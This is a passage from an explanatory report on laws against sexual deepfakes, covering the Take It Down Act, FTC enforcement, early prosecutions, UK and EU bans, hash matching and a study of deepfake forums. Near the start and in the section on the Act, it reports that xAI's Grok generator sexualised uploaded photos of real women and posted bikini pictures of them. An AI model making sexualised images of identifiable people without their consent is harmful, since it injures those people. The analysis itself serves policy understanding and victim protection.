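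To block only pictures of Asato, xAI would also have to keep a template of her face and compare it with new requests. That could work for someone who agrees to it, but it would protect only one politician, who was able to sue. If xAI refused to sexualise any uploaded photo, it would not need to know who was in it.

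## Laws against sexual deepfakes and what they have changed

A private lawsuit like Jess Asato's is slow and expensive, and few people who appear in sexual deepfakes could bring one. Legislators have therefore made publishing such pictures a crime, ordered platforms to remove them and, most recently, banned some of the tools. The main American law, the Take It Down Act, covers publishing and removal. Its criminal provisions took effect when President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement.

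### What the Take It Down Act makes a crime

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate picture, made or altered with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, which can be psychological. If the person is a minor, they must prove that the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or otherwise abuse the child, or to arouse someone.

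The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person depicted is an adult and three years if the person is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months if it depicts an adult and 30 months if it depicts a minor. A parallel offence covers genuine intimate pictures, and older laws with much longer sentences still cover child pornography. Under the Act, agreeing to the making of a picture does not count as agreeing to its publication.

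The Act does not make it an offence to create a fake if the maker never publishes it or threatens to. It also covers only intimate pictures, which must show exposed genitals or female nipples, sexual fluids or sexual conduct under a definition taken from a 2022 law. Most of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January 2026 would probably fall outside that definition.

The requirement that a fake look authentic could also make cases harder to prosecute. In the first case to end in a conviction, the victim noticed that the pictures looked glossy and that the body wasn't hers, according to *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck's review of the early prosecutions. The defendant pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether a reasonable person would have been fooled. A defendant might also argue that a pornographic actress has already exposed her body commercially. Such performers were among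 the most popular subjects of the models on Civitai.

### The duty to remove pictures within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to give people a way to report intimate pictures of themselves that someone published without their consent. A valid request contains the person's signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture and a short statement that they believe in good faith it was published without their consent. A representative can file the request for them. The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

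The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, including messages. It also applies to any site that publishes non-consensual intimate pictures as a regular part of its business. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are most sites that choose their own content, such as a newspaper with a comment section.

The removal duty is broader than the crime. A platform must act on a valid request whether or not anyone intended harm, and this part of the Act has no exception for matters of public concern and no requirement that a fake look authentic. But it does not require platforms to search for unreported pictures, or to block a removed picture when someone uploads it again.

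The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act against platforms and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. Victims can't use the Act to sue a platform that ignores them.

### The audit of X and the problem of false reports

The best evidence that platforms needed a legal duty to remove sexual deepfakes comes from *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, a 2024 audit of X by Li Qiwei and colleagues. They posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures from their own accounts, then reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright violations. Within 25 hours, X had removed all the pictures reported as copyright violations, but after more than three weeks it had removed none of the others.

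The test was small, but the difference is far too large to be chance. If X had removed 11 percent of the pictures reported as non-consensual nudity, a sample of 25 would have had about a 5 percent chance of showing no removals. The true rate could therefore have been a little above zero, but it was far below the rate for copyright. The law probably explains the difference. An American platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from liability for the copied material, whereas in 2024 no federal law punished X for ignoring a report about nudity. The Take It Down Act was meant to create the same incentive for intimate pictures.

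The audit also supports the main objection to the Act, that platforms will remove lawful material because checking a complaint costs more than obeying it. X removed every picture in the audit's copyright complaints, even though American copyright law may not protect purely AI-generated pictures. Before the Act passed, groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends free speech online, warned that people would use false reports against lawful pornography, journalism and political criticism. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against intimate image abuse and had long wanted a federal crime, opposed the removal rules for similar reasons. Trump added to these concerns in March 2025 by telling Congress that he would use the bill for himself too, saying nobody was treated worse online.

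The Take It Down Act has no counter-notice and no specific penalty for a false request. Under copyright law, a person whose post is removed can file a counter-notice to get it restored, and anyone who knowingly files a false claim can be liable for damages. The Act also protects platforms from liability for removing a lawful picture in good faith, but not for leaving a picture up in good faith, so a cautious company will remove too much.

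Supporters reply that delay does more harm. Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill, often told the story of Elliston Berry, a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate made fake nudes of her. Snapchat took months to remove the pictures and acted only after Cruz's office intervened. Supporters can also point out that a request must be signed and that the FTC punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply", which leaves a platform some room to reject obviously invalid requests.

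The reply is convincing for most reports. A moderator can easily see that a news article or a cartoon is not a nude picture, so this law is harder to abuse than a ban on false political claims would be. The reply is much weaker for consensual pornography, because the picture is intimate and only the people involved know whether everyone consented. A counter-notice would help the performers in it, though the picture would need to stay offline during the dispute. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject, so outsiders will struggle to find out how often platforms wrongly remove material.

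### Warning letters

The week before the duty began, the FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. On the day it began, the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that had ignored valid requests or gave people no way to submit one. A day or so later, the FTC (2026) announced warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools.

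In the model letter, dated 20 May, the FTC (2026) told each company that it appeared to be covered by the Act and had failed to provide a process for removal requests. The FTC asked each company to reply within 48 hours about its plans to comply, and said the letter was not "a formal determination" that the company had broken the law.

The letters apply the Act to businesses it doesn't fit well. A nudification site typically gives the finished picture to the user who ordered it, and the woman in it may never learn which site made it, so a removal form is of little use to her. A site could also add a form and continue making fake nudes. The Act fits better when a site also displays users' pictures in public galleries. Still, the FTC used the letters to warn operators that it was watching, and it can rely on them as a record if it later seeks fines.

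In September, the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide that directs victims to the complaint website if a platform has done nothing after 48 hours.

### Seized domains and the first prison sentence

In June 2026, American authorities seized the domain names CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, the first such seizure under the Act. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the sites showed hundreds of thousands of fake pictures and videos of actresses, athletes, journalists, legislators and the first ladies of several countries.

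Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared their evidence with France under an international convention on cybercrime. French police then arrested a man in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. The arrest probably matters more than the seizure of the domain names. Seizing a domain name makes a site hard to find but leaves the files on the server, and an operator who is still free can publish them under another name. American authorities could seize these names easily because an American company manages all addresses ending in .com, but they have less power over many other endings.

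The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Ohio. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. He sent women he had dated, and their mothers, fake sexual pictures of the women, and threatened to send the pictures to others unless he received real nudes. Beck describes how Strahler comforted one of the women by text even though he was the anonymous sender she feared. Local police arrested him, but the messages started again three months later.

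Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as 404 Media reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The Act can't account for most of that sentence, because publishing forgeries of an adult carries at most two years. He had also admitted to cyberstalking and to producing obscene material depicting child sexual abuse, so prosecutors could probably have won a long prison sentence without the new law.

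Two cases in Brooklyn depend on it much more directly. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a 51-year-old from New Jersey and a 20-year-old from Texas with publishing thousands of fakes. The victims included elected officials, celebrities and acquaintances of the defendants, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) reported that the older man allegedly posted at least 240 albums of famous women. The younger man's alleged targets included recent high school graduates, and Beck writes that one album used yearbook pictures. Investigators identified the older man by matching his profile picture with driving licence records. Neither case had reached a verdict when Beck reviewed them in July.

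NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, presents the early cases as proof that the authorities are enforcing it in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). The cases do show this, but the defendants were unusually prolific or persistent, and one used his own face as a profile picture. Beck doubts that the Act will do as much about the former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) likewise cites experts who say such prosecutions are becoming harder. Federal prosecutors have limited time, and a school case with one victim will rarely be their priority.

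The DEFIANCE Act would help such victims by letting them sue without waiting for a prosecutor. The Senate's version covers people who knowingly share a sexual forgery or make one intending to share it. A victim could claim $150,000 without proving the exact amount of her loss, or $250,000 if the forgery was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The bill is stalled in the House. Even if it becomes law, a victim will need to know who made the picture, and she will collect little if that person is a teenager with no money.

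### Laws against making fakes and against the tools

The law in England and Wales covers people whom the Take It Down Act does not. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been an offence there since January 2024, even if the person sharing it meant no harm. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence to create an intimate fake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague therefore commits a crime even if he never shows it to anyone, as does someone who posts her photo on a forum and asks a stranger to make one.

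Making sexual deepfakes in private is hard to detect because the only evidence may be on the maker's phone. The offence is still useful when police find such pictures during another investigation, and it makes clear that creating them is wrong. Medeiros and colleagues see a gap even in these laws, because they don't deter the people who write guides, train models and run nudification apps. They found links to 54 commercial apps of this kind on six Reddit forums. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would also ban the creation and supply of nudification tools.

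The EU acted against the tools by amending its AI Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers systems designed to make such material and general-purpose systems whose providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Companies that violate the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

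The second part of the ban matters more because it reaches companies like xAI, which can say that their generators have many other uses. It also gives companies that host generators a strong financial reason to check uploaded photos. Courts and regulators will have to decide what counts as a reasonable measure, and in OpenAI's own tests, some forbidden pictures got through even several layers of filters. The ban will do less to deter anonymous operators outside Europe who have no assets there. It took effect only days ago, and there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice.

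Minnesota's law prohibits companies from offering nudification technology to people in the state. An early version of the bill proposed penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns both Grok's pictures and nudification apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to be unconstitutional.

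Minnesota has a harder case to make than prosecutors do under the Take It Down Act. Those prosecutors can point to a picture, a victim and the harm of publication, while a law on tools applies before any of these exist. But laws against sexual fakes protect people from a specific injury, so they avoid the central weakness of the election laws in California and Hawaii, which require judges to decide which political jokes might mislead voters. A law limited to sexual pictures of identifiable people who have not consented, with an exception for companies that take reasonable precautions, would have a better chance in court than a flat ban.

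### How hash matching works

The Take It Down Act requires a victim to find each posting before she can report it. Hash matching lets her report a picture once, and can block it before it is posted. StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, has offered this since 2021. A separate American service for minors, also called Take It Down, is older than the Act.

A user chooses the picture on her own phone or computer, and StopNCII's software calculates a hash of it there. Only the hash leaves the device, so nobody at StopNCII sees the picture. StopNCII sends the hash to participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit, which compare it with hashes of the pictures on their services. If a picture matches, the company can check it against its rules and remove it.

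For still pictures, StopNCII uses a perceptual hash called PDQ, developed at Facebook. The program reduces the picture to a small grid of brightness values. It then calculates 256 numbers that describe the broad pattern of light and dark and ignore fine detail. It finds the median of these numbers and writes a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the others. The result is a string of 256 bits. To compare two pictures with hashes $h$ and $g$, the software counts the positions in which they differ:

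$$d(h, g) = \sum_{i=1}^{256} |h_i - g_i|$$

A distance of 0 means the hashes are identical, and Facebook recommends counting a distance of up to 31 as a match. Compressing or slightly brightening a picture barely changes its broad pattern, so a copy's hash might differ in, say, 10 bits and still match. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ by chance in about half their bits, or about 128. If each bit were an independent coin toss, that number would typically vary by about 8, and the limit of 31 is about 12 times that amount below 128. False matches between unrelated pictures are therefore very rare.

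The system can't catch a newly generated picture because its hashes are calculated from patterns of brightness and don't identify the person shown. If a user generates another fake of the same woman in a different pose, with a different background, the light and dark areas are in different places. Its hash is about as far from the first one as the hash of a landscape would be. A second fake made from the same photo might match if the program changed only a small area, but such matches aren't reliable.

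Raising the limit from 31 to 120 would not help either, because it would match large numbers of unrelated pictures. Face recognition could find new fakes, but it would also find the victim's ordinary holiday photos, and a platform would have to store a template of her face and search everyone's uploads for it.

StopNCII also needs a copy of the picture, which a woman who took a nude photo herself usually has, but a girl who hears that boys in her class are passing round a fake may not. Matching is still worthwhile because much of the harm comes from repeated copying. The fear that a picture will resurface was one of the worst parts of the abuse for the victims McGlynn and colleagues interviewed, and a shared list of hashes addresses that fear, at least on the platforms that use it.

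Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom proposed in June 2025 that certain services be required to use hash matching to detect intimate image abuse. In the United States, the FTC has advised businesses to use hashing to keep removed pictures from reappearing, according to the National Law Review, but the Take It Down Act does not require it.

### Three sites after the Act passed and MrDeepfakes closed

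MrDeepfakes was the best-known website for sexual deepfakes. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its forum for them. A service provider later cut the site off, and it closed around 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. The timing suggests that the provider was reacting to the Act, but nobody has confirmed this.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other sites. They left two unnamed to avoid sending visitors there. Site A is a large forum with a section for fakes, and Site B is an image site where users tag their own posts. The third site was 4chan's board for adult requests. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 percent asked for a sexual fake, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.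 The data covered 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025.

Simply comparing activity before and after the Act would be misleading, because a whole site may be growing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore built what economists call a synthetic control. They combined other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted so that the mixture followed the fakes section as closely as possible before 28 April 2025, when the House voted. The mixture then served as an estimate of what would have happened otherwise:

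$$\text{gap}_t = Y_t - \sum_j w_j X_{j,t}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of posts in the fakes section in week $t$, $X_{j,t}$ is the number in another section $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are never negative and add up to 1. To use invented numbers, suppose two other sections had 1,000 and 2,000 posts a week, and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gave 1,250, the same as the fakes section. If the first later rises to 1,100 and the second stays at 2,000, the expected number for the fakes section is 0.75 × 1,100 + 0.25 × 2,000 = 1,325. If it actually has 2,000 posts, the gap is 675.

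To judge whether a gap was unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the Act had targeted it. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the estimate fit after April, with the sharpest divergence ranked first.

| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Site A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
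| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

The results are good evidence that the Act's passage and the closure of MrDeepfakes did not reduce activity on these sites, but much weaker evidence that the two events caused the growth. Activity on Site A began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around a British deadline under the Online Safety Act. 4chan's trend around the vote is hard to interpret because the site was offline from 14 to 25 April. Ranking first among ten could also happen by chance one time in ten.

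A bigger problem is that the comparison sections contained ordinary pornography. If AI tools improved or became easier to find in the summer of 2025, posts of AI-made pictures would have grown faster than posts in the other sections even without a law. Site B's "AI-generated" tag may also include pictures of invented people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that the site's "Celebrities" posts could have fallen because users stopped using a risky label.

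The researchers attribute the growth mainly to users moving from one site to another. They did not track individual users, and such movement is probably only part of the explanation. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts after about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and the increase on Site A alone was more than five times that rate. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier than average in its last months, and each of its videos took more work to make than a picture. Even so, most of the extra posts on Site A probably came from new demand or easier tools, and would have appeared somewhere even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

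Medeiros and colleagues found, in data from the second half of 2025, that many forum users knew about the laws and weren't worried. When the data ended, nobody had been convicted under the Act and the government had seized no domain, so users were reacting to a new criminal law that prosecutors had hardly used. The study can't show whether the 48-hour duty works, because its data ended more than seven months before the duty began.

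The duty's effects would also be hard to see on these three sites. Site A has no formal removal process and seems to ignore copyright notices, and its records point to Belize. 4chan explains how to file a request under the Act, but its posts usually disappear within days anyway. Site B generally removes material on request, so the duty might make some difference there. The duty should have the largest effect on ordinary social networks, where a victim's friends and colleagues are likely to see the picture and where the company has money to lose.

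The Act makes it awkward to measure that effect in the obvious way, by repeating the audit of X. A removal request now needs the signature of the person shown or her representative, and a statement that she believes the picture was published without her consent. Researchers who post pictures of invented people can't honestly provide either, and a volunteer who agreed to the test couldn't honestly make the statement because she would have consented to the publication.
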